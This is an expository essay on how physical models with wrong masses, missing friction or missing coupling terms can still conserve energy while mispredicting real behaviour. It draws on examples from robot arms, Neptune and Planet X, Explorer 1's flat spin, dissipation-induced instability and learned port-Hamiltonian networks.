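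Astronomers face the same ambiguity. If we multiply every mass in the Solar System by c and divide the gravitational constant G by c, the Lagrangian is multiplied by c and no orbit changes. Astronomers can therefore calculate the product of G and the Sun's mass from planetary motion, but not the mass in kilograms. The Astronomical Almanac's *IAU (1976) System of Astronomical Constants* (2003) obtains the mass by dividing that product by G, which gives 1.9891 × 10³⁰ kg. MDWiki's *Planetary mass* gives 1.9884 × 10³⁰ kg and explains that laboratories know G to only about one part in ten thousand. The 0.035% difference between the two masses does not by itself change any planet's predicted position.

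A known force fixes the overall scale of the masses. *Uniform Complete Observability of Mass and Rotational Inertial Parameters in Adaptive Identification* (2021) considers a rigid body moving under known control forces and moments τ, without gravity or drag. Its equation of motion is τ = M dv/dt + C(v)v, where C depends on the same masses and moments of inertia as M. If τ were zero, doubling every mass and moment of inertia would still satisfy the equation. A nonzero τ rules this out if its value is right. If an engineer overestimates all the motor torques in a robot arm by 10%, the fitted masses also come out 10% too large. The model still predicts the correct response to each motor current, but it overestimates the arm's weight.

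### A motor that is too weak for the real arm

Suppose the real arm is 1 m long and carries 1 kg, but the mass in the model is 0.5 kg. A planner has to raise the arm from hanging to horizontal with a motor that delivers at most 5 N·m. Holding the arm at an angle θ from its hanging position takes a torque of mgl sin θ, which is largest when the arm is horizontal.

| | Model (0.5 kg) | Real arm (1 kg) |
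|---|---|---|
| Period of small free swings | 2.01 s | 2.01 s |
| Torque needed at the horizontal | 4.9 N·m | 9.8 N·m |
| Work needed for a slow lift to the horizontal | 4.9 J | 9.8 J |
| Slow lift with at most 5 N·m | passes the horizontal | stalls at 31° |

In the model, the motor is strong enough to lift the arm at every angle, though with a margin of only 2% at the horizontal. The real arm stalls about 31 degrees from hanging, where 9.8 sin θ = 5. The model conserves energy throughout the lift, with the motor doing 4.9 joules of work and the arm gaining 4.9 joules of potential energy, but the real arm needs twice as much.

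The motor can raise the real arm to the horizontal with a backswing, but not with a single push. If it suddenly applies the full 5 N·m to the hanging arm, the arm swings up to about 65 degrees and falls back. If the motor first pushes the arm away from the target side until it stops at 65 degrees, and then reverses, the arm passes the horizontal on the target side with 9.4 joules of kinetic energy.

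In the model, the backswing only makes the movement longer. An optimizer that prefers short movements will therefore choose the direct lift over the backswing, even though only the backswing works on the real arm. This is a case of model exploitation, in which the optimizer chooses a plan that is better than another in the model but worse in reality.

If the mass in the model is too large, for example 2 kg, the planner would reject lifts that the real arm can perform. With a strong enough motor, the controller would apply 19.6 N·m to hold the arm horizontal, and the real arm would accelerate upwards at 9.8 rad/s². One static torque measurement reveals whether the mass is too large or too small. At 30 degrees, the real arm needs 4.9 N·m to stay still, but the 0.5 kg model predicts 2.5 N·m.

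### Recoil from a thrown tool

A conserved momentum is no better evidence of correct masses than a conserved energy. Suppose that a 50 kg robot base floats at rest in space and throws a tool, so that the two separate at 5 m/s. Let M be the mass of the base, m that of the tool and V the recoil speed of the base. The tool then moves at 5 − V in the other direction. The total momentum is zero before and after the throw, so MV = m(5 − V), and

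V = 5m/(M + m).

Throwing a 1 kg tool makes the base recoil at 0.098 m/s, and throwing a 2 kg tool makes it recoil at 0.19 m/s. The total momentum is zero in both cases, because the forces between the base and the tool are equal and opposite whatever their masses. If the tool is 1 kg in the model but 2 kg in reality, the model predicts that the base will drift 5.9 metres in a minute, when it actually drifts 11.5. A planner that must keep the recoil below 0.1 m/s would accept the throw, and the real recoil would be almost twice the limit.

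The energy also balances, with the throw taking 12.3 joules in the model and 24.0 joules in reality. These figures assume that the throwing mechanism fixes the separation speed. If it instead delivers 12.3 joules regardless of the load, the 2 kg tool separates at only 3.6 m/s, and the recoil is 0.14 m/s.

The recoil formula also illustrates the scaling ambiguity, because V depends on the two masses only through their ratio. An observer who sees the base recoil at 0.19 m/s can infer that the tool is 1/26 of the total mass, but not its mass in kilograms. The observer could work that out from the energy the throw uses.

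### What a robot's joints can reveal

Known motor torques fix the overall scale of a robot arm's masses, but many individual constants remain hidden. Each rigid link has ten inertial parameters: its mass, the mass multiplied by each of the three coordinates of its centre of mass, and six numbers that describe its rotational inertia. For an arm with N links, we can collect all 10N parameters in a vector π. The joint torques are then linear in π:

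τ = Yπ,

where the matrix Y depends only on the joint angles, velocities and accelerations. An engineer can record a motion, compute Y and fit π by least squares.

The fit has no unique answer if some change δπ satisfies Yδπ = 0 for every possible motion, because such a change cannot be detected from the joint torques. Iriarte, Plaza and colleagues (2017) explain in *Drawbacks and alternatives to the numerical calculation of the base inertial parameters* that the motion depends only on the non-constant terms of the energies, so a change in mass that leaves these terms unchanged has no effect. Engineers therefore work with base inertial parameters, a minimal set of combinations of the original parameters that determines all the joint torques.

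*Observability in Inertial Parameter Identification* (Wensing, Niemeyer and Slotine, 2017) shows that undetectable changes in inertial parameters are transfers of inertia between neighbouring links. For example, a 1 kg point mass on the axis of an elbow joint follows the same path whether it is attached to the upper arm or the forearm, so the kinetic energy, potential energy and every joint torque are the same. The same holds for an infinitely thin rod along the joint axis.

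If the links can otherwise move freely, a hinge allows three independent transfers of this kind. A sliding joint allows six, because the two links always rotate together and any part of their rotational inertia can be assigned to either. But the outer link's mass can still be found from the force along the sliding joint.

Fewer parameters can be identified when an arm is bolted to the floor. If its first link turns only about a vertical axis, the link's moment of inertia about that axis is the only one of its ten parameters that affects the torques. Wensing and colleagues count 36 identifiable combinations among the 60 link parameters of the PUMA 560, a classic six-joint industrial arm. The SCARA, a four-joint arm for picking and placing parts, has only 8 among 40. Its joints all turn about or slide along vertical axes, so its links never tilt and the vertical distribution of their mass does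 not matter.

These hidden errors don't affect the joint torques when the arm moves while bolted down, but they matter once the arm is used differently. Wensing and colleagues show this with the Cheetah 3, a four-legged robot from MIT. They simulated a bench test in which one leg swings from a fixed mount, and fitted the leg's parameters to the resulting joint torques. The fitted model had zero torque error on the bench. But when they used it for the same leg movements on a galloping robot, its prediction of the vertical force on the body was off by 59.6 N (root mean square), about the weight of 6 kg.

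Part of the reason is that the leg's total mass cannot be determined from the joint torques on the bench. The bench data fixed 17 combinations of the leg's parameters, while data from the galloping robot fixed 21. The size of the force error is probably not typical, because the fit deliberately ignored design data, which an engineer would normally use for a starting estimate. But the data were noise-free and the equations correct, so the error came entirely from what the bench test could not measure. Wensing and colleagues suggest adding a force and torque sensor at the base to measure the forces that do not appear in the joint torques.

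Even identifiable parameters can be estimated only from suitable motions. If a robot holds an object still in different orientations, the torques depend on the object's mass and centre of mass but not on how spread out the mass is. *Fast Object Inertial Parameter Identification for Collaborative Robots* (2022) proves a similar result for a reduced model that omits the object's rotational inertia. Suppose a 2 kg object consists of two 1 kg weights, each 30 cm from its centre. Held still, it requires the same torques as a compact 2 kg block with the same centre of mass, but twisting it with an angular acceleration of 20 rad/s² takes 3.6 N·m, while the block needs almost none.

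In other mechanisms, a parameter may have an effect too small to be useful. The wheel hub of a car suspension, for example, mostly moves up and down and hardly rotates. Iriarte and colleagues found that ordinary double-precision arithmetic could not reliably separate parameters with a tiny effect from those with none. They solved this with higher-precision arithmetic and symbolic formulas. These methods determine which combinations of parameters are identifiable in principle, but measurement noise can still hide a tiny effect.

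Physical constraints rule out some values. *System Identification under Constraints and Disturbance* (2026) writes the parameters in a form that guarantees a positive mass. This excludes impossible answers, but it can't distinguish a 2 kg forearm from a 3 kg one if both fit the torques. To tell them apart, the engineer has to weigh the parts, use design data or measure forces outside the joints. Even identifiable values can be wrong when the fit is good, because a fitted mass can compensate for physics that the model leaves out.

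### Neptune's mass and the search for a further planet

In the 1840s, Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams attributed irregularities in the motion of Uranus to an unseen planet, and observers found Neptune in 1846 close to the predicted position. For decades, some astronomers took later irregularities in the motion of Uranus as evidence of another unknown planet, but a wrong mass for Neptune turned out to explain much of the discrepancy.

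*The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (Batygin, Adams and colleagues, 2019) compares the predictions with the real planet. Le Verrier's planet had 36 times the Earth's mass and was, on average, 36 times as far from the Sun. Neptune has 17 times the Earth's mass and is 30 times as far away. The effect on Uranus depended mainly on the planet's mass divided by the square of its distance, so a heavier planet farther out could produce much the same pull. On these rounded figures, Le Verrier's mass was 2.1 times too large, but the ratio was only 1.5 times too large. As with the robot arm, the motion constrained a combination of constants better than it constrained the mass.

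Small discrepancies remained after 1846. Percival Lowell inferred a further planet from those of Uranus. He called it Planet X and gave it about seven times the Earth's mass. Clyde Tombaugh found Pluto near the expected place in 1930, but its mass is about 3,200 times too small to have caused the discrepancies, and the search continued.

Voyager 2 flew past Neptune in 1989, which gave astronomers a much better value for the planet's mass. Tables published by IERS, an international service that maintains astronomical reference standards, give the ratio of the Sun's mass to Neptune's as 19,314 in DE200, an older model of planetary motion, and 19,412.24 in the later DE405. Neptune is therefore 0.5% lighter than astronomers had thought. The difference is about 0.09 Earth masses, less than the mass of Mars.

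Myles Standish of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory reanalysed the motion of Uranus using Voyager's value for Neptune's mass. His study, published in *The Astronomical Journal* in May 1993, was the first to use this value, according to a New York Times report in the Roanoke Times (1993). *How Well Do We Know the Orbits of the Outer Planets?* (2009) summarises his finding that the supposed anomalies vanish when one uses this value and adjusts the orbit of Uranus to match.

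Croswell (1993), in *Hopes Fade in Hunt for Planet X*, reports that Standish found no deviation of Uranus from its expected path over the previous 160 years. Standish attributed the remaining irregularities to observational errors. For example, most of those between 1895 and 1905 came from a single telescope and were absent from the data of two others that observed Uranus in the same period. Robert Harrington of the U.S. Naval Observatory, who had long searched for Planet X, agreed that the new mass reduced some key discrepancies but denied that it eliminated them.

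Standish's explanation of the irregularities relied on a refitted orbit and errors of observation as well as the revised mass, so Batygin and colleagues slightly oversimplify when they write that the revised mass fully resolved them. The revised mass has held up, and a later IERS table gives a ratio of 19,412.237.

A simulation of the Solar System conserves its energy equally well with either value. The comparison with observations revealed a discrepancy but not its cause. Le Verrier also proposed a planet inside Mercury's orbit to explain why Mercury's orbit turns 43 arcseconds per century faster than the known planets could account for. Batygin and colleagues calculate that a planet of about three Earth masses with a three-day orbit would have produced the same effect. The actual cause was general relativity, so no correction to a mass in Newton's equations would have been right.

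More recent searches for a distant planet have the same problem. Researchers have used measurements of the distance to the Cassini spacecraft at Saturn to test where such a planet could be. *Can the gravitational effect of Planet X be detected in current-era tracking* (2022) cites Pitjeva and Pitjev's finding that including the mass of the Kuiper belt, the band of small bodies beyond Neptune, reduces the discrepancies in these measurements. The paper therefore lets the masses and orbits of the known bodies vary when it examines how well observations can constrain the unknown planet's mass. The current Planet Nine hypothesis is less vulnerable to such errors than Lowell's was, because it is based mainly on the clustered orbits of distant Kuiper belt objects.

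## Missing friction and other energy losses

Leaving out friction changes the kinds of motion a model can produce, whereas a wrong mass changes its numerical predictions but leaves the motion much like that of the real system. With friction, a block on a spring eventually comes to rest wherever it starts. A Hamiltonian model cannot reproduce this, because a patch of starting states would have to shrink to a point in phase space, and Hamiltonian motion preserves the patch's area.

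Suppose the block has mass m = 1 kg and frequency ω = 10 rad/s, and friction exerts a force of −c dq/dt with c = 0.2 kg/s. The area of the patch then shrinks as e^(−ct/m), and the swings shrink as e^(−ct/2m), to 37% of their original size after 10 seconds. If the model omits friction, a block released 1 mm from its rest position swings 1 mm to either side forever. The resting state is still stable, meaning that nearby states stay nearby, but they no longer approach it.

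### A small push at resonance

Now let a motor push the resting block back and forth with a force F cos ωt, where F is 0.1 N, about the weight of 10 grams. Because the push has the same frequency as the free swings, it stays in step with the block's velocity and keeps adding energy. Without friction, the solution is

q(t) = (Ft/2mω) sin ωt,

so the amplitude grows by 5 mm every second without limit. With friction, the solution is very nearly

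q(t) = (F/cω)(1 − e^(−ct/2m)) sin ωt,

and the amplitude levels off at F/(cω) = 0.05 m.

| After 100 seconds | Undamped model | Real oscillator |
|---|---|---|
| Amplitude | 0.5 m | 0.05 m |
| Stored energy | 12.5 J | 0.125 J |
| Work done by the motor | 12.5 J | 2.25 J |
| Energy lost to friction | 0 J | 2.125 J |

In both columns, the stored energy changes by the work put in minus the energy dissipated, as the power balance requires. In the model, the motor's average power at time t is F²t/(4m). Over 100 seconds this adds up to F²t²/(8m) = 12.5 joules, which is exactly the energy of a block that swings half a metre to either side. The model's stored energy is 100 times too large, but it matches the motor's work in the model, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the error. An engineer would have to measure the real motor's work or the real block's swing to discover it.

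A short test would reveal little of the model's error. After one second, the model predicts an amplitude of 5.0 mm, and the real amplitude is 4.8 mm. After ten seconds, the model predicts 50 mm, and the real amplitude is 32 mm.

The modelled amplitude grows without limit only if the motor pushes at exactly the oscillator's natural frequency. If the motor runs 1% too fast, the amplitude rises to 0.10 m and falls back to zero every 63 seconds. The cycle repeats forever because, in the model, the free swing that began when the motor started never fades. In the real oscillator, the free swing dies out and the amplitude settles at 0.035 m.

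### When leaving out friction is cautious

Leaving out friction is often cautious, because a system without it keeps more of its energy and moves farther and faster. Suppose a block must not hit a wall 0.2 m away. The undamped model predicts a collision after 40 seconds, but the real block never gets closer to the wall than 0.15 m. An engineer who relies on the model would fit a bumper that the machine doesn't need.

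But if the block has to reach a switch 0.2 m away, the same model predicts success after 40 seconds, although the motor can never complete the task. In the undamped model, an optimizer can reach any amplitude with even the weakest motor by extending the run. Whether leaving out damping is cautious therefore depends on the goal.

Friction can also make a system unstable, because losing energy can drive the system away from a desired state that is not an energy minimum. When the desired state is a minimum, as with the robot arm under a proportional-derivative controller, losing energy brings the system closer to it.

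### Explorer 1

Explorer 1, the first successful US satellite, went into orbit in 1958. It was a slender cylinder about 2 metres long, spinning around its long axis. According to NASA, the rotation kept its four flexible whip antennas extended. Likins (1966), in *Effects of Energy Dissipation on the Free Body Motions of Spacecraft*, reports that the satellite initially spun at about eleven revolutions per second around an axis that was meant to stay fixed in space. Within one orbit of about 90 minutes, the axis was tracing a cone with a half-angle of roughly 60 degrees.

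The theory of rigid bodies predicts no such change. Let I₁, I₂ and I₃ be the moments of inertia about the body's three principal axes, and let the body spin at a rate S around the first. A small unwanted rotation ω₂ around the second axis then obeys

d²ω₂/dt² = S² [(I₃ − I₁)(I₁ − I₂)/(I₂I₃)] ω₂.

If I₁ is the largest or smallest of the three, the bracket is negative and ω₂ oscillates. If I₁ lies between the other two, the bracket is positive and ω₂ grows. Explorer 1 spun around its axis of least inertia, so a rigid model predicts a stable spin. An integrator that conserved the model's energy and angular momentum would reproduce that spin for as long as the simulation ran.

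The real antennas bent back and forth, and the bending turned mechanical energy into heat. Forces inside the satellite cannot change its angular momentum L, however. A body that spins around an axis with moment of inertia I has L = Iω and E = Iω²/2, and therefore

E = L²/(2I).

For a given angular momentum L, a satellite has the most energy when it spins about its axis of least inertia and the least when it spins about its axis of greatest inertia. If it loses energy while L stays constant, its spin therefore shifts away from the first axis and towards the second.

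For a body with inertia I_a about its long axis and I_t about any axis across it, the formula also covers the states in between. If the long axis makes an angle θ with the direction of the angular momentum, then

E = (L²/2)(cos²θ/I_a + sin²θ/I_t).

According to Likins, I_t was about 75 times I_a for the early Explorers. At 60 degrees, E is 26% of its starting value, so the satellite had lost about three quarters of its rotational energy in that first orbit. It ended in a flat spin, turning end over end. By the formula, this motion has 1/75 of the original energy and takes about 7 seconds per turn.

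Explorer 3, launched in March 1958, had no whip antennas. Its cone started at less than 10 degrees and took a week to reach 60. The antennas on Explorer 1 therefore sped up the change, but other energy losses produced the same result more slowly. Likins adds that Explorer 1's antennas happened to resonate with the forces that shook them.

The energy argument is not a rigorous proof, because it leaves out the energy stored in the bent parts and assumes that the body can only settle into a steady spin around a principal axis. Likins describes idealised bodies with movable parts that lose energy and still spin stably around the axis of least inertia. He still accepts the rule for real spacecraft. He finds no published statement of it before satellites flew, although Euler had formulated the equations for rigid bodies in 1750. Ronald Bracewell of Stanford had anticipated the effect while tracking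 Sputnik 1.

Engineers can use the same loss by building a satellite that is short and wide. The intended spin is then around the axis of greatest inertia, and dissipation removes any wobble. The communications satellite Syncom carried a small tube partly filled with mercury for this purpose.

### Dissipation-induced instability

Explorer 1 is an example of what mechanicians call dissipation-induced instability. A simpler case is a charged ball of unit mass on a smooth, round hilltop in a vertical magnetic field. The hill pushes the ball outwards with a force of twice its distance from the top, and the field pushes it sideways with a force of three times its speed. With friction of strength d, the horizontal motion is

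d²x/dt² = 2x + 3dy/dt − d·dx/dt,
d²y/dt² = 2y − 3dx/dt − d·dy/dt.

When d is zero, the ball can circle the hilltop at either 1 or 2 radians per second, and every motion is a combination of the two, so the ball stays near the top. The sideways force does no work, so the energy is the kinetic energy minus x² + y². For a circle of radius a at the slower speed, the energy is a²/2 − a² = −a²/2.

Friction lowers the energy, and the slow circle can only lose energy by getting wider. With d = 0.01, its radius grows by a factor of e every 100 seconds, while the faster circle shrinks. Even the slightest friction therefore makes the ball spiral away from the top, although the frictionless model predicts that it stays nearby forever.

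For any number of coordinates, the linear equations of motion are

M d²q/dt² + (D + G)dq/dt + Kq = 0,

where M contains the masses, D the friction, K the stiffness, and the antisymmetric matrix G the sideways forces, which mechanicians call gyroscopic. Writing v for dq/dt, the energy is E = vᵀMv/2 + qᵀKq/2. Differentiating it makes G drop out and leaves dE/dt = −vᵀDv. Suppose K has a negative eigenvalue, so that some small displacement has negative energy. If friction acts on every motion, a system that starts there keeps losing energy and cannot return to the equilibrium, where E is zero.

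Kirillov and Verhulst (2009), in *Paradoxes of dissipation-induced destabilization or who opened Whitney's umbrella?*, trace the result to Thomson and Tait, who showed in 1879 that small damping can undo gyroscopic stabilisation. Chetaev later extended the theory, and the theorem is named after all three. In *Dissipation Induced Instabilities*, Bloch, Krishnaprasad, Marsden and Ratiu proved a version for steady motions such as a spin. Their version assumes that the dissipation is internal and leaves the conserved momentum unchanged, as on Explorer 1. *Secular Instability and the Turning-Point Principle for Rigidly Rotating Viscous Stars* (2026) extends the theorem to systems with infinitely many degrees of freedom.

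Omitting energy losses matters more the longer the system runs. *Irreversibility of mechanical and hydrodynamic instabilities* (2017) gives the example of a spinning top that stands upright at first but always falls over eventually if it loses mechanical energy. But the instability's growth rate is generally proportional to the dissipation, as *Orbital stability in static axisymmetric fields* (2018) explains, so a nearly frictionless system may stay near its equilibrium for a very long time. The Trojan asteroids still cluster around two gyroscopically stabilised points on Jupiter's orbit, even though drag should make those points unstable. A frictionless model of the Trojans is therefore good enough for many purposes, although its predictions for the distant future are wrong.

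A different mechanism operates when an outside force supplies energy. Krechetnikov and Marsden, in *Dissipation-induced instabilities in finite dimensions*, conclude that there are two major classes of dissipation-induced instability and that these cover all the generic cases. In 1952, Hans Ziegler studied two upright rods of length l, joined to each other and to the ground by elastic hinges of stiffness c. A load P pressed on the free end and always pointed along the upper rod. Without friction, the rods were stable up to P = 2.086 c/l. With a damping coefficient b in both hinges, Kirillov and Verhulst give the limit as

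P = (41/28)(c/l) + b²/(2ml³),

where m is the mass on the upper rod. As b approaches zero, the limit falls to 1.464 c/l, not to the frictionless value. A model without friction therefore overstates the safe load by 42%, however small the real friction is. Even a rough guess at a small b would give a much better answer than zero.

It also matters where the friction acts. For a flexible rotating shaft, damping in the stationary parts helps stability, while damping in the rotating parts harms it. Kirillov and Verhulst cite a result by Smith from 1933 that such a shaft becomes unstable above

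Ω = ω(1 + δ/ν),

where ω is the frequency at which the undamped shaft whirls, δ is the stationary damping and ν the rotating damping. If the two are equal, the limit is twice ω. If δ is only a tenth of ν, the limit is 1.1 times ω. An engineer who enters the correct total damping but assigns it to the wrong part could therefore approve an unsafe speed.

### Models and integrators that include losses

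The standard repair is to add the losses to the model explicitly. For friction proportional to velocity, physicists use the Rayleigh dissipation function, cv²/2 for the block, whose negative derivative with respect to v is the friction force. A port-Hamiltonian model extends Hamilton's equations in a similar way. In the notation used here, the form given in *Structure- and Stability-Preserving Learning of Port-Hamiltonian Systems* (2026) is

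dx/dt = (J − D)∇H + Bu, with output y = Bᵀ∇H.

The antisymmetric matrix J carries energy between the parts of the system, the symmetric matrix D removes it, and B describes how the inputs u act. D must be positive semidefinite, meaning that it can never add energy. The term with J cancels as before, and the power balance becomes

dH/dt = −(∇H)ᵀD∇H + uᵀy.

For the block, the only nonzero entry of D is c, in the momentum equation. The first term is then −cv², the rate at which friction removes energy, and the second is the motor's force times the block's velocity.

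The integrator also has to handle the losses carefully. With a step of 0.01 seconds, Euler's rule adds 1% to the energy per step while friction should remove only 0.2%, so the energy of the undriven block doubles in less than a second even though the equations include friction. One remedy is to alternate leapfrog with a step that multiplies the momentum by e^(−ch/m), the exact effect of friction over a time h. Leapfrog preserves area in phase space, so the combined step shrinks the area by exactly the right factor.

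The average vector field method can reproduce the power balance exactly at any step size h. Let g again be the averaged gradient of H. If the change in the state is h(J − D)g + hBu, its dot product with g gives the change in H as −h gᵀDg + h gᵀBu. The first term is the energy lost, and the second is the work put in.

These methods track the losses in the model, which may differ from the real ones. If the modeller enters c = 0.1 kg/s for the driven block instead of 0.2, the simulated amplitude levels off at 0.10 m, twice the real value. Energy still balances, because the motor supplies 0.05 watts and friction removes the same amount.

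A model can have the wrong form of friction as well as the wrong amount. Suppose the block's friction is actually dry, with a constant force of 0.0785 N opposing the motion. At an amplitude of 0.05 m, it removes the same 0.016 joules per swing as the viscous friction above. If the motor's force doubles to 0.2 N, the viscous model predicts an amplitude of 0.10 m. With dry friction, both the motor's work and the loss grow in proportion to the amplitude, so the loss stays below the motor's work and the swings grow by about 5 mm every second.

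Likins describes a satellite design that used a ring-shaped channel of viscous fluid to damp the satellite's wobble. An analysis that ignored the fluid's reaction on the satellite predicted that the wobble would fall to 37% of its initial size in 14 seconds. A later analysis that included the reaction gave an upper estimate of 17 minutes for the same drop. Both models lost energy, but at rates that differed by a factor of up to about 70.

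### Losses learned from data

When the friction law is unknown, researchers can train a neural network to estimate it from recorded motion. Sosanya and Greydanus (2022), in *Dissipative Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, trained a pair of networks, one to output an energy H and the other to output a dissipation function. On a strongly damped spring, the pair's mean squared error in the predicted rates of change was 0.000058, compared with 0.63 for an ordinary Hamiltonian neural network (HNN), which must conserve energy. On recordings of a real pendulum, the pair predicted the energy about nine times as accurately as the HNN.

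They then multiplied the learned dissipation function by a constant to predict the spring's motion with half or twice the friction. The predictions were close to the true motion, although the networks were trained on only one friction coefficient. This is a stronger test than accuracy on the original motion because it depends on the networks having correctly separated friction from the rest of the dynamics.

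The training objective alone doesn't guarantee that separation. The networks add the gradient of the dissipation function to Hamilton's equations for H. For a damped spring with dq/dt = p and dp/dt = −q − 2p, the natural answer is H = (p² + q²)/2 with a dissipation function of −p². But H = (p² + q²)/2 + pq with a dissipation function of −(p² + q²)/2 gives exactly the same equations. Halving the dissipation function in the second version gives dq/dt = p + q/2, when it should be p for any friction coefficient. Sosanya and Greydanus note that numerical decompositions of this kind are not unique.

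Zhong, Dey and Chakraborty (2020), in *Dissipative SymODEN*, used the port-Hamiltonian form. Four networks learned the inverse mass, the potential energy, the effect of the input and the dissipation matrix. The test system was a simulated pendulum with

dq/dt = 3p and dp/dt = −5 sin q − 0.3p + u.

The true dissipation matrix has 0.1 in its momentum entry and zeros elsewhere. The learned mass and input effect matched the true ones well, and the potential energy was off by an almost constant amount, which has no effect on the motion. The learned dissipation matrix did not match, but the average test error was still only 1.25, against 7.52 for the same kind of model without dissipation. The prediction error alone would not have revealed that the learned friction was wrong.

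Zhong and colleagues addressed this with a second design, which represents the angle by its sine and cosine and uses measured velocities instead of momenta. They report that it learned the dissipation matrix much better, probably because it takes the rate of change of the angle directly from the velocity, so the network can't put spurious friction into that equation. But the training data also changed, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. The learned functions matched the true ones only after rescaling by a factor of 0.357. Their scale was ambiguous, as it is for masses, because the network also had to learn the strength of the input.

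Later work has found much larger ambiguities. *GENERIC-FNO* (2026) trained networks on the same simulated fluid flow from different random starting points. The share of the motion they attributed to dissipation ranged from 0.001 to 1.000, with no change in accuracy. *Pseudo-Hamiltonian Neural Networks with State-Dependent External Forces* (2022) points out that damping can also be hard to separate from outside forces that depend on the state. For the block, friction of 0.3 kg/s plus a motor that pushes with 0.1 kg/s times the velocity produces the same motion as friction of 0.2 kg/s and no motor, until someone switches the motor off.

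Some architectures guarantee that the learned system is stable. *Stable Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2025) does this by forcing the learned energy to have a single minimum, and reports more robust predictions from limited data. But the guarantee applies to the learned dynamics, not to the real system, and the method suits only systems with one equilibrium. Imposing such a constraint on a model of Explorer 1 around its intended spin would exclude the instability that occurred.

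Independent knowledge of the system can resolve an exact ambiguity that more data of the same kind cannot. *PHAST* (2026) compares models that learn the mass, potential energy and friction together with models that are given some of them in advance. Fixing the mass and potential energy keeps the friction term from absorbing errors in the other two and improves the recovery of the real friction. An engineer could weigh the block, measure the spring's stiffness and then record how fast the free swings fade. If the friction is viscous and the block weighs 1 kg, swings that shrink to 37% of their initial size in 10 seconds give c = 0.2 kg/s.

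## Missing or wrong coupling between parts

A coupling term is a term in the energy function or the equations of motion through which one part or direction of motion affects another. A model that lacks one still conserves its total energy. It often also conserves quantities that vary in the real system, such as the separate energy of each part. An engineer can then give a valid proof that one part of the model will never gain energy from another, even though it does in the real machine.

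### Two blocks and a weak spring

Two 1 kg blocks slide without friction, each attached to a wall by a spring of stiffness k = 100 N/m. A weak third spring of stiffness κ = 1 N/m joins the blocks. The first block and its wall spring have energy H₁ = p₁²/2 + kq₁²/2, the second block and its wall spring have energy H₂ of the same form, and the joining spring stores H₁₂ = κ(q₁ − q₂)²/2. The true energy function is H_true = H₁ + H₂ + H₁₂. A modeller who overlooks the joining spring writes H_m = H₁ + H₂.

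In the model, H₁ and H₂ have no variables in common, so {H₁, H₂} = 0 and each of them stays constant. In the same way, a model of ten machines that ignores the floor they share conserves ten separate energies. The real H₂ changes at the rate

{H₂, H₁₂} = κ(q₁ − q₂)v₂,

which is the joining spring's force on the second block times that block's velocity.

Suppose the second block is at rest, and someone pulls the first block a = 10 cm to one side and lets go. In the model, the first block swings forever with an energy of 0.5 joules, and the second never moves. Leapfrog keeps the second block exactly in place at every step, so a smaller step size would not reveal the error.

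The real blocks have two simple patterns of motion. They can swing side by side at √k = 10 rad/s, which leaves the joining spring unstretched, or in opposite directions at √(k + 2κ) = 10.0995 rad/s. Letting go of the first block starts an equal mixture of the two:

q₁ = (a/2)(cos 10t + cos 10.0995t),
q₂ = (a/2)(cos 10t − cos 10.0995t).

At first the two patterns cancel at the second block. The faster pattern gradually gets ahead, and after π/0.0995 = 31.6 seconds it leads by half a cycle. The patterns then cancel at the first block, which has almost stopped, while the second swings 10 cm to either side. All the energy moves from the first block to the second in about fifty swings, and it returns over the next fifty.

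During this exchange, H₁ + H₂ stays between 0.500 and 0.505 joules. This sum is the model's energy evaluated along the real path, so an engineer who checked only the total, using recordings accurate to 1%, would not detect the missing spring. The sum varies so little because the joining spring never stores more than 0.005 joules. More energy than that can pass through the spring over time, so a plot of H₂ alone would show the error within seconds.

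A weaker joining spring only delays the transfer. At 0.1 N/m, all the energy still reaches the second block, but it takes 314 seconds. If the modeller includes the spring but enters 0.5 N/m instead of 1 N/m, the model has no false conserved quantity, but its transfer takes 63 seconds. When the real first block has almost stopped, the first block in the model still has half the energy.

Leaving out a weak coupling is often harmless, because one part transfers all its energy to the other only when their frequencies closely match and there is little friction. If the second wall spring has a stiffness of 110 N/m instead of 100, at most about 4% of the energy reaches the second block. With matched springs and friction of 0.2 kg/s on both blocks, the second block's swing peaks at 1.8 cm after 9 seconds and then dies away.

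### A limit that the model can never break

Suppose the first block is a shaker, which does more useful work the farther it swings, and the second carries a delicate instrument. The designer tells an optimizer to keep the second block's swing below 2 cm. In the model without the joining spring, every plan meets this limit, so the optimizer can drive the first block as hard as the motor allows.

If the motor swings the real first block 10 cm to either side at 10.05 rad/s, the joining spring pushes the second block with up to 0.1 N at that block's natural frequency. The second block's swing then builds up to about 5 cm, as with the driven block in the section on friction. Without friction, it would keep growing by 5 mm every second. To stay within the limit at this frequency, the motor must swing the first block no more than 4 cm to either side.

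Given a choice between 4 cm and 10 cm, the optimizer picks 10 cm, which is a case of model exploitation. The model's power balance is correct throughout. A heavier penalty for disturbing the second block would not change the choice, because that disturbance is zero in the model. For the same reason, the penalty does not steer the optimizer away from the frequency at which the real second block responds most.

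The engineer can still make a weaker claim by bounding the force that any overlooked coupling exerts on the second block. A force F changes the block's energy at the rate dH₂/dt = Fv₂, and |v₂| is at most √(2H₂), so for a 1 kg block √(2H₂) grows at a rate of at most |F|. If the force never exceeds 0.11 N, a block that starts at rest needs at least 0.9 seconds to reach a swing of 1 cm. In the frictionless example above, it takes 2.0 seconds. The bound holds whether the force comes from a spring, a cable or a shaking floor, but it limits the disturbance only for a certain time, whereas the false conservation law, if it were true, would limit it forever.

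### False conservation laws for Mercury

Planets exchange little energy over long times, but their orbits slowly change shape and direction. An orbit's eccentricity, which describes its shape, is 0 for a circle and approaches 1 for a very long, thin ellipse. In the eighteenth century, Lagrange and Laplace calculated these slow changes by averaging over the planets' revolutions. *Chaotic Disintegration of the Inner Solar System* (Batygin, Morbidelli and Holman, 2014) explains that, to a first approximation, the averaged orbits behave like a set of linked oscillators.

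In that approximation, every pattern of motion keeps its amplitude forever, so the eccentricities stay within fixed limits. *General relativistic precession and the long-term stability of the solar system* (Brown and Rein, 2023) recounts that this seemed at first to prove the planets stable for all time. Around 1840, Le Verrier included further terms and found that they made important corrections, so astronomers could not rely on the simpler theory over indefinitely long periods.

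Batygin and colleagues built a series of models of Mercury's averaged orbit to find which terms allow the orbit to become unstable. One part of the model describes the eccentricity and the direction of the orbit's long axis, and another describes the orbit's tilt. Without a coupling term between the two, each part has its own conserved quantity, and chaotic motion is impossible.

With the coupling term, the orbit is chaotic, and the distance between neighbouring solutions grows by a factor of e in about 1.1 million years. But the Hamiltonian of the averaged orbit stays constant, and at this value Mercury cannot reach very high eccentricities from its present orbit. In this model, one could prove that Mercury never crosses the orbit of Venus.

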